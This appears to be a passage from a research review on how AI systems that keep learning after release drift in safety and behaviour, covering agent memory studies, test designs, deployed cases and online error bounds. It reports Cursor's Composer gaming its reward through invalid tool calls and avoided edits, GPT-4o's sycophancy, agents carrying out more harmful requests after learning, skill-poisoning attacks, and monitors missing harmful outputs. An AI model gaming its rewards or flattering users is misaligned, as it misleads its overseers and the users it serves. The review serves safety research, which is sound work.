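Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience is enough to make agents less safe. Agents running on seven models, whose weights stayed fixed, collected notes from ordinary web or household tasks and then took three safety tests. In all 21 comparisons, the share of harmful requests the agents carried out rose after learning, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

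Notes make the prompt longer, and a long prompt can itself make a model perform worse. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser. In these tests, the agents kept adding notes as they worked.

| Model | Before learning | With learned notes | With extra text instead |
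|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra text had little effect, so the cause was mostly the notes' content. The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe.

Some of the increase came from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the household test, 38.9% of these cases arose mainly because the notes corrected formatting errors that had previously stopped the agent from completing the task. An agent can therefore cause more harm after learning even if it is no more willing to do so.

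The agents became less safe early on, and none returned to its original level. In runs of about 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

### A twin that does not learn

An agent can pass a test and later fail the same questions by chance. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each learning agent with a twin that used the same model but couldn't keep updates. If the twin handles a task safely and the learning agent does not, the task's difficulty can't explain the difference. Repeating the comparison over many tasks also makes chance a less likely explanation.

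The agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, appointments, bank records and similar data. Each of the 48 sequences contained five learning tasks and five safety tests. During the learning tasks, the learning agent received feedback and could change its instructions, memory procedures or tools, depending on the sequence. The researchers then switched learning off and gave both agents the safety tests. In one case, the learning agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, although it should have removed them by default.

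Across three models and 720 tests, the learning agents completed 47.2% of tasks and the twins 35.7%. The learning agents failed on safety in 316 tests, or 43.9%, while the twins never did. The safety failure rate was highest for agents that could change their tools (55.8%), followed by those that could change their instructions (38.8%) and their memory procedures (37.1%).

The twins' perfect record is a result of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They started with tasks that the non-learning agent had completed safely, then repeatedly revised them in search of versions where only the learning agent failed. Counting every version they tried gives a more balanced comparison:

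| | Twin safe | Twin failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning agent safe** | 2,088 | 242 |
| **Learning agent failed** | 514 | 591 |

The learning agents failed in 32% of these 3,435 attempts and the twins in 24%. At that rate, the twins would have failed about 175 of the 720 final tests if nobody had selected those tests. Only the learning agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the twin failed in 242. Chance alone should make these two numbers about equal, so the difference is good evidence that learning caused additional failures. The gap of 8 percentage points is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, though, because the search was designed to find this kind of failure. Many attempts were also revisions of the same task, so together they provide less evidence than 3,435 independent attempts would.

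Comparing the learning agent with its twin shows that the learning process made a difference, but not which update was responsible. To test whether a particular update was responsible, researchers would need another agent that differs from the learning agent only in that update.

### Drift in stored memories

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe two ways memory can go wrong over time. In semantic drift, repeated summarising gradually distorts facts. In procedural drift, an agent reinforces poor ways of working. Even if each rewriting had a 98% chance of preserving a fact, the fact would have only a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewritings. Lam and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and did not measure such a rate.

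An accurate memory can also cause errors if the agent applies it to an unrelated task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as thrift or impatience, and then tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories still affected the settings agents chose when using tools. Across eight models, the rate of degraded settings was 38% to 83% with these memories and 5% to 12% with neutral ones. Dabas and colleagues refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test, so the rates in everyday use could be much lower.

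Some changes in behaviour are desirable, since users change their minds. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested models over several sessions and found that those that adapted strongly to the user resisted drift poorly, while those that kept closely to facts missed legitimate changes in the user's views. A tester who counts every changed answer as a failure would therefore favour systems that ignore new information.

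Deleting a bad memory may not undo its effects. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called SkillJack, in which an agent turns poisoned records into reusable skills. After the original records were deleted, 80% of the attacks that worked through these skills still succeeded. This weakens the argument that stored memories are safer than learned weights because an operator can delete them.

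The survey also warns against comparing rates from different studies. An attack success rate may be a share of attempts to retrieve a memory in one study and a share of accepted updates in another. The 20.6% for Shao and colleagues' coding agent and the 43.9% in SEABench therefore don't show which agent was safer. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes measuring the share of saved updates that later cause unsafe or incorrect behaviour. Some published figures come from simulations rather than real agents, such as the 42% fall in task success projected in *Agent Drift* (2026).

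### When learning makes agents safer

Learning can also improve safety. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) lets the safety mechanisms around an agent learn from what happens in use, and compares this with a version whose mechanisms stay fixed. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of safety tests for agents, continued learning reduced the measure of unsafe behaviour by 3.61% and raised task success by 1.95%. On Agent Security Bench, which tests agents against attacks, it reduced the measure of unsafe behaviour by 14.85% and raised task success by 50.67%.

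Zhao and colleagues used the web tasks from Agent-SafetyBench as one of their three tests, and all seven of their models got worse on it. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the opposite results is that Zhao and colleagues' agents stored ways to complete tasks, while the system in *SafeCoEvo* also learned which actions were risky.

A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled what the agents stored about them. When the agents stored only successful completions, they became steadily less safe. When they stored refusals, alone or with completions, most of the increase in unsafe behaviour disappeared, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks, which suggests that they had started to refuse too much. *SafeCoEvo* reports improvements in both safety and task success, so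 this trade-off may not be inevitable.

SEABench also contains some favourable evidence. In 242 attempts, the twin failed and the learning agent did not. Some of these differences must be due to chance, but learning may have prevented some of the failures. The learning agents also completed more tasks than their twins for eight of the nine combinations of model and changeable part.

The experiments show that whether learning makes an agent more or less safe depends on the feedback it receives and on what it stores, neither of which appears in a record of inputs and outputs from before release. Counting the studies on each side would not tell us how often learning makes agents less safe, because researchers who study a risk usually design tests that are likely to reveal it, while those who propose a safety method choose tests on which it might help.

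### Testing whole trajectories

Most of these experiments follow only a few trajectories. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a more systematic method, though they have not yet tested it themselves:

1. Testers run many copies of a system in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from real users. Each copy goes through its own series of interactions, which testers can script, simulated users can produce, or the system can partly choose.
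2. Each copy receives feedback and learns as it would in use.
3. At regular intervals, the testers pause learning and measure what the copy can do and what it tends to do.
4. The testers use these records to train a monitor that predicts a copy's later behaviour from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.

The sandbox would show which kinds of behaviour a system can develop and how often ordinary use leads to them. The monitor would make predictions for individual copies after release. It should report how uncertain each prediction is, and warn when a copy becomes harder to predict or someone seems to be manipulating it.

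*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) already uses parts of this method. It compares ten agent configurations, testing each before learning and after each of five opportunities to update. Repeated testing can reveal a skill that an agent gains after the second update and loses after the fourth, which a single test at the end would miss. The tests also check whether agents adapt when a rule they have learned goes out of date.

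The number of copies matters as much as the number of tests. By the rule of three, testers need about 60 copies with independent histories to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of histories. Those copies should also receive their tasks in different orders, since *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats task order as one source of fragility. Even then, sandbox tests can miss attractors, the states a system tends to settle into, if few of the tested histories reach them.

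### Simulated users, short runs and model judges

Testers also have to decide where the interactions come from. The benchmark *ContextEcho* (2026) runs 23 models on the same 1,242-turn coding session to test whether their personas drift. Using one session makes the models easy to compare, but a real user would have responded differently to each of them. Simulated users can respond to each model, but if they are more patient or more predictable than real people, the agent will learn from unrealistic feedback.

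The runs are also short. Shao and colleagues' simulated customer service lasted 100 rounds, Zhao and colleagues' longest runs had about 800 learning steps, and even the *ContextEcho* session had only 1,242 turns, while a popular product can handle millions of requests a day. We can't tell whether a curve that levels off after a few hundred steps will stay level for a year.

Most of these studies use a language model to judge the results. Suppose that a judge misses a share $m$ of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is $p$, the measured rate is

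$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

With $m$ and $f$ both at 10%, a true increase from 10% to 30% appears as an increase from 18% to 34%. As long as the judge makes errors at the same rates before and after learning, and $m + f$ is below 1, these errors make a change look smaller but can't create one. But if learning also makes the agent's answers longer or more confident, the judge may make errors at different rates in the second test, and the result can then show a change in safety that never happened. Having people check responses from before and after learning would help detect this.

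SEABench used Kimi K2.5 both as one of its three tested models and as the judge. Kimi K2.5 had the highest failure rate of the three, at 60.8%, so there is no obvious sign of bias in its own favour.

### Forecasting behaviour from context

Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working example of a predictive monitor. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) predicted how a language model's answers change as its context fills with examples. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, and five personas, including a narcissist and a psychopath. They gave the model up to 128 example questions with the answers a persona would give, then asked it a new yes-or-no question.

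Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers as the persona would after $N$ examples. Bigelow and colleagues use the formula

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m.$$

$b$ describes the model's initial tendency, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly the examples change it. The last term represents activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity towards or away from the persona with strength $m$. The researchers estimate $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from the model's answers.

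For an illustration without steering, take $b = -8$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Examples in context | 0 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of persona's answer | 0.03% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

A tester who stopped at 16 examples would see a model that almost never follows the persona. With the formula and the right parameter values, the tester could calculate that the persona takes over at 64 examples. But this prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the tester used 0.55 instead of 0.5 for the exponent $1-\alpha$, the calculation would give about 44 examples.

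The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's measured probabilities in held-out data, and at 0.97 with the points at which the persona took over. However, Bigelow and colleagues held out data by steering strength, not by context length. The result shows that the formula can predict behaviour at a new steering strength when the fitting data cover the same range of context lengths. It doesn't show that the formula can use short contexts to predict behaviour in much longer ones, which a monitor of a deployed system would have to do.

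The setting was also simple, in that all the examples in a context pointed towards the same persona, whereas real users send mixed signals and an agent with long-term memory also decides what to store. The formula fitted averages over many contexts better than individual cases. The study is encouraging evidence that even abrupt changes can follow a regular pattern, but forecasting one deployed agent's behaviour over several months is much harder.

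### Objections to trajectory testing

Pacchiardi and colleagues address the objection that testing the system after every update, as researchers in online learning already do, is simpler than their proposal. They reply that this works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think existing filters that block harmful outputs remain useful, but expect them to miss some new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late. SEABench provides some evidence from a different kind of monitor, which Das and colleagues built to read an agent's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. For agents that had changed their tools, it caught only 54.8% of harmful outputs, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

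Critics could also say that developers already explore possible behaviours by fine-tuning models and attacking them before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar, but argue that current practice ignores how a particular copy is being used. They also consider the objection that users already build too many kinds of agent for anyone to test, and reply that these agents learn too, at least within a session, so testing their trajectories is part of the solution.

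The most serious objection is that every general-purpose learning system might be chaotic or have many attractors, in which case no monitor could make reliable long-range forecasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that this is possible and argue that only experiments can settle it. This is a good reason to start testing, but it leaves open what developers should do if the objection is correct. If chaos were the only problem, sandbox tests could still measure average failure rates, as with the logistic map.

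## What deployed systems have shown

Deployed systems interact with millions of real users, so their records can show changes that sandbox tests are too short to produce. But nobody designed these records as experiments, so to interpret one we need to know what the developer tested beforehand, what changed, how people noticed, and whether the system was learning continuously or the developer had replaced it with a new version.

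### How much deployed models learn

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that the weights of models such as Claude and GPT-4 do not change through conversations with users. In May 2026 Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that learning through context and memory was already widely used, and that changing weights after deployment was a subject of research. Neither account names a general-purpose chatbot whose weights change while people talk to it.

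Some products come close to learning continuously. Jackson and colleagues, for example, retrain the Cursor coding model on live use several times a day. Large chatbots also learn from their users, but more slowly. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks.

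| Part of the state | Where it changes in use | Time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Chatbots and agents generally | One turn of a conversation |
| Stored memory | ChatGPT's memory, agents that edit files | Whenever the system saves something |
| Weights, through frequent releases | Cursor's code-suggestion and coding models | About 1.5 to 5 hours |
| Weights, through occasional releases | ChatGPT | About ten weeks for GPT-4o |

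When a chatbot answers the same question differently a month later, outsiders often cannot tell whether it has stored something about the user, the developer has released a new version, or the answer varied by chance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that developers disclose little about how often they update their models.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the case people cite most often, and one of the hardest to interpret. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 with the persona of a young American. At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Within hours it was repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline within about a day, by which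 time it had tweeted more than 96,000 times (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*), or more than once a second.

In its apology for the chatbot Tay, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft said that it had built in filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. It blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

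This leaves the role of learning unclear. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) uses Tay as an example of how hard it is to validate continuous learning, but gives no evidence about the mechanism. If users could get Tay to repeat their words, a frozen chatbot with the same function would have posted the same tweets. The remarks that Tay composed itself suggest more than repetition, but they could have come from the context of a single conversation. To show that Tay had learned something lasting, one would have to compare the replies it gave before and after the attack to people who took no part in it. Microsoft published no such comparison. The case is good evidence that tests with cooperative users can fail to predict what happens with hostile ones, which is a problem for frozen systems too.

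### An update that trial users liked

OpenAI has published much more about an update to GPT-4o, which it began releasing on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw four days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests run before the release. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm that a malicious user might attempt. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test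 for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

The update added users' ratings as a new reward signal in training, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

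The weights did not change between the tests and the release, so the test results still applied to the released model, but the tests did not measure the behaviour that went wrong. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings the model had just been trained to earn. If people reward flattery, a model that learns from their ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts ratings will show an improvement. A system that learns continuously from ratings would have this problem continually if its developer also used the ratings to monitor it.

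OpenAI spent two days watching early use and feedback before it was clear that something was wrong. It then changed the model's standing instructions, which took effect quickly, and restored the earlier version over about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI could correct the model for all of them at once because they shared one set of weights and OpenAI had kept the old set. If each user had a separately trained copy, the company would need a saved earlier state for every copy and would have to work out how far back to take each one.

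### The goblins

The sycophancy became obvious within days, but OpenAI took months to trace another habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that the model was too familiar, and while OpenAI was investigating its verbal tics, a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them. They found a change that no falling test score had revealed: "goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers than before the launch, and "gremlin" was 52% more common.

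This did not seem alarming until the numbers rose again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select, accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but as training went on, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Some of the model's answers also went into the data for later training, which reinforced the habit.

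OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality but mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. The company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI released each of these models as a separate version, but the versions form a kind of trajectory because what one model wrote became training data for later ones. Testing each version by itself can miss a slow trend across them. If a habit became 2.75 times as common with each of four releases, it would end up about 57 times as common as it was at the start. A habit that began in one answer in 100,000 would then appear in about one in 1,750, which could still be too rare for a general test to detect.

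The habit was easier to trace because it involved an unusual word that anyone could count. A gradual increase in overconfidence could spread in the same way and be much harder to trace, because it has no such keyword.

### Retraining every few hours

Of these cases, Cursor's products come closest to continual learning in the weights, and their published results are mostly good. Jain reports that a new code-suggestion model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones. In an A/B test, edits by Composer, the larger coding model, stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures.

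Composer also learned two unwanted habits from live use, and a simplified version of the reward for the code-suggestion model helps to explain them. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does better by offering no guess when $p$ is below 25%, which is what Cursor wants, since bad guesses can interrupt people.

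Cursor's model Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write, and the share of its responses with edits began to fall. Cursor runs test suites on every new version, but it reports that it caught this problem through monitoring and then changed the reward.

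Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that exploits its reward is easier to catch in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will react badly when it isn't. This seems right for broken tool calls, which annoy users, but it is less reassuring for habits users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

### The same name on two dates

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data or rewards, but they can ask it the same questions on two dates. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

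| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composite numbers, accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that ran and passed as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing questions, accuracy | 86.6% | 82.4% |

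The study's mathematics result reflected a change in GPT-4's default guess, but many people mistakenly took the study as proof that the model had got worse. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the result as a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", the June version almost always guessed "composite", and neither was really checking for divisors.

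Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. The March version's 84% may overstate its skill, because about two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range they used are even or end in 5, and so are easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors for that reason.

The result for code depends even more on the scoring. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, which stopped them from running. With the marks removed, its success rate was 18 points higher than in March instead of 42 points lower. The test had only 50 problems, so chance could have produced the 18-point rise.

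Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model gets most of its abilities from its long initial training, which developers rarely repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. They found no evidence in the study of lost abilities, but they accepted that a change in behaviour can break a product just as badly. For example, software that runs a model's code directly will fail if the code arrives inside formatting marks. The study does show a change in behaviour, which is the relevant result for someone who wants to know whether past test results will predict later outputs.

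Average scores can also understate how much a system has changed. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. For GPT-3.5, 27% of answers to the opinion questions changed between the two versions. To check that this was not just randomness, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice and found that answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

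None of this shows that the models were learning in use, since OpenAI had released two fixed versions. *ChatLog* (2023), which tested ChatGPT repeatedly over several months, also found that performance changed in steps, as one would expect if OpenAI occasionally replaced the model. ChatGPT's score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58% to 48% between March and April, and its performance shifted notably again between June and July, but it was stable in between.

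A deployed model can be replaced without a change of name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and recorded whether the chatbot being tested encouraged those ideas over 20 turns. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same programming interface, under the same model name, and its behaviour reversed within two months. The name ended in "latest", which allows OpenAI to switch it to a new version.

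Kirgis and colleagues also compared the programming interface, which researchers normally use for tests, with the chat website that most people use. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. Results from the programming interface can therefore be wrong about the website even on the day of the test. The measurements were fairly rough. There were 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two human graders' scores for individual turns had a correlation of only 0.41.

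*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews studies of this kind and points out that none reports the smallest change it could have detected. A tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9%, at the usual 5% significance level.

Test results also depend on the system's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off the step-by-step reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. An operator who turns reasoning down to save money could therefore expose a change that earlier comparisons had missed.

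### Prediction models in hospitals

Medical researchers have tracked prediction models for much longer than anyone has tracked chatbots. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop acute kidney injury, and tested them on data from the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risks. The models had not changed, so the drift must have come from changes in the patients, their treatment or the way hospitals recorded them.

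Retraining a model on recent data may not fix the problem, because using the model can distort that data. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a group of patients has a 40% risk of dying, and doctors respond with extra care that halves the risk. In the new records, only 20% of these patients die. A model retrained on these records without accounting for the extra care will rate such patients as lower-risk. If doctors then give them less care, more of them will die, even though the retrained model fits its data perfectly.

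Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They set the threshold of a mortality model so that it flagged 90% of the patients who died. After one round of retraining, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag, fell by 9% to 39%, depending on how well the simulated treatment worked and how often doctors followed the model. A hospital could avoid some of this loss by recording which patients received extra care because of the model.

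### Missing comparisons

We can't estimate how often learning goes wrong from cases like these, because people write about failures but rarely about uneventful updates. Suppose 1% of updates cause a serious problem, and the public hears about all of those but only one in a thousand of the rest. Then about 91% of the updates the public hears about would be failures. Failures can also be underreported, since companies may not disclose problems that nobody outside has noticed, and Cursor's posts advertise the products they describe.

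Unchanged copies for comparison are also rare. A/B tests provide one for a short time, but only the company sees the full results, and it chooses what to measure. Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI had kept both available. Narayanan and Kapoor say it did this for only a few months at a time. Without the old version, a difference in behaviour between two dates could come from new weights, new standing instructions or a different safety filter.

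Most of the cases also involve updates made in separate steps. The new GPT-4o did not change while OpenAI examined it, so a better test could have caught the sycophancy before release. We can therefore learn little from such cases about states that a system reaches only through use. Most of the evidence on learning in memory still comes from controlled experiments, because the changes in real products are spread over millions of private accounts.

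Developers could fill part of this gap by keeping a frozen copy of the model in service, like the twins that could not learn in the SEABench experiments. If Cursor sent a randomly chosen 1% of its code-suggestion requests to such a copy, it would have about four million cases a day to compare with the model that keeps learning. Differences between the two would then be due to learning and not to changes in what programmers were working on.

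## Error bounds and alarms that remain valid while the system learns

Comparing a system with a frozen copy shows developers how far learning has changed it, but does not limit how often it will be wrong. Some methods are mathematically guaranteed to limit errors, or to raise an alarm when errors become too frequent, even if the system updates after every case and the data change in unexpected ways. These methods work because the system, or someone watching it, keeps receiving feedback and responding to it, not because they can predict later behaviour from a test before release.

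### Staying close to the best available rule

Suppose that a mail filter can choose between $K$ rules for recognising junk mail, and finds out after each message which rules were right. It could use exponential weights, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997 in a version called Hedge. The filter

1. gives each rule a weight of 1;
2. picks a rule at random for the next message, with probabilities proportional to the weights;
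3. works out the loss $\ell_i$, between 0 and 1, that each rule had or would have had on that message;
4. multiplies each rule's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, and returns to step 2.

The filter's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Write $L$ for the filter's expected total loss after $T$ messages and $L^*$ for the best rule's total loss. Then

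$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The proof uses the sum of the weights, $W$, which starts at $K$ and ends at no less than $e^{-\eta L^*}$, the best rule's final weight. By Hoeffding's lemma, $\ln W$ falls by at least $\eta \ell - \eta^2/8$ on each message, where $\ell$ is the filter's expected loss on that message. Summing over the $T$ messages gives $-\eta L^* \le \ln K - \eta L + \eta^2 T/8$, which rearranges to the bound.

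The best learning rate is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$, which makes the bound $\sqrt{T \ln K / 2}$. With 10 rules and 10,000 messages, the bound is 107, or about 0.011 per message. The proof does not depend on where the losses come from, so the bound holds even if an opponent who knows all the weights writes the messages, as long as the opponent can't foresee the random picks. There is at most a 5% chance that bad luck in those picks adds more than about 0.012 per message to the loss.

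The bound is relative to the best of the ten rules, so if that rule is wrong about 30% of messages, the filter may be wrong about 31%. The bound can also permit very long runs of errors. Suppose one rule is always right for the first 5,000 messages and always wrong afterwards, a second rule does the opposite, and the other eight are always wrong. Every fixed rule fails on at least half the messages, so the bound allows the filter to fail on 51%. Exponential weights does perform about this badly. After 5,000 messages the first rule is so far ahead that the filter picks it at least 98% of the time for the next 4,900, although that rule is now wrong about every message.

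A developer can reduce this problem by comparing the filter with a larger set of rules that includes those of the form "use one original rule up to a certain message and another from then on". This set contains about 900,000 rules, including the ten original ones. Because the bound depends on $K$ only through its logarithm, the allowance rises only from 0.011 to 0.026 per message. One of the combined rules makes no errors in the example, so the filter's expected failure rate would be at most 2.6%.

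Feedback is often less complete than the algorithm requires. A code-suggestion model's feedback shows whether the user accepted the suggestion it made, but not whether they would have accepted others. Exp3, a version of the algorithm, needs only the loss of the rule it picked. Its expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$, or about 0.068 per case with 10 rules and 10,000 cases.

None of these bounds applies to a single input. If 100 of the 10,000 messages are of one kind, a filter whose total loss exceeds the best rule's by 107 could have failed on all of them. Regret also compares the system with other rules only on the cases that actually arrived. When users react to what a system does, another rule would have produced different cases, so low regret does not show that the system did nearly as well as that rule would have done in its place.

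The rules can be complex, and they can change over time. A developer could run exponential weights on two candidates, a frozen snapshot and the same model as it continues to learn. Over 10,000 cases, the combination's expected loss would then be at most 0.006 per case above that of the better candidate, however badly the learning went. This is a large margin if the snapshot fails on only one case in a thousand. But if the developer expects about ten failures from the better candidate and sets a higher learning rate for the weights, a sharper bound limits the combination to about 14 expected failures. To use this method, someone has to find out how both candidates would have done on every case.

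### Prediction sets that respond to errors

Conformal prediction's answer sets miss the true answer more often when new cases stop resembling the old ones, as they did in the earlier example of noisy digit images. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) found a similar drop in coverage on engineering data. Under the most severe shifts, such as concrete older than any in the training data, mean coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for 11 methods that aimed for 95%.

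These methods learned nothing from the new cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, showed what feedback can add. Let $\alpha$ be the share of cases in which the user will accept a set that misses the true answer, and let $\alpha_t$ be the error level that the method uses to build the set for case $t$. A lower level gives a larger set. Once the true answer is known, the method sets

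$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 if it contained it, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.02, each miss lowers the level by 0.018 and each success raises it by 0.002. If the level falls below 0, the next set includes every possible answer. If it rises above 1, the next set is empty.

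These two extremes keep the level within limits. An all-inclusive set can't miss, so the level rises again after it, and an empty set always misses, so the level falls. As each step is smaller than $\gamma$, the level always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\left(T\alpha - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t\right).$$

Solving for the error rate and using the limits on the level,

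$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

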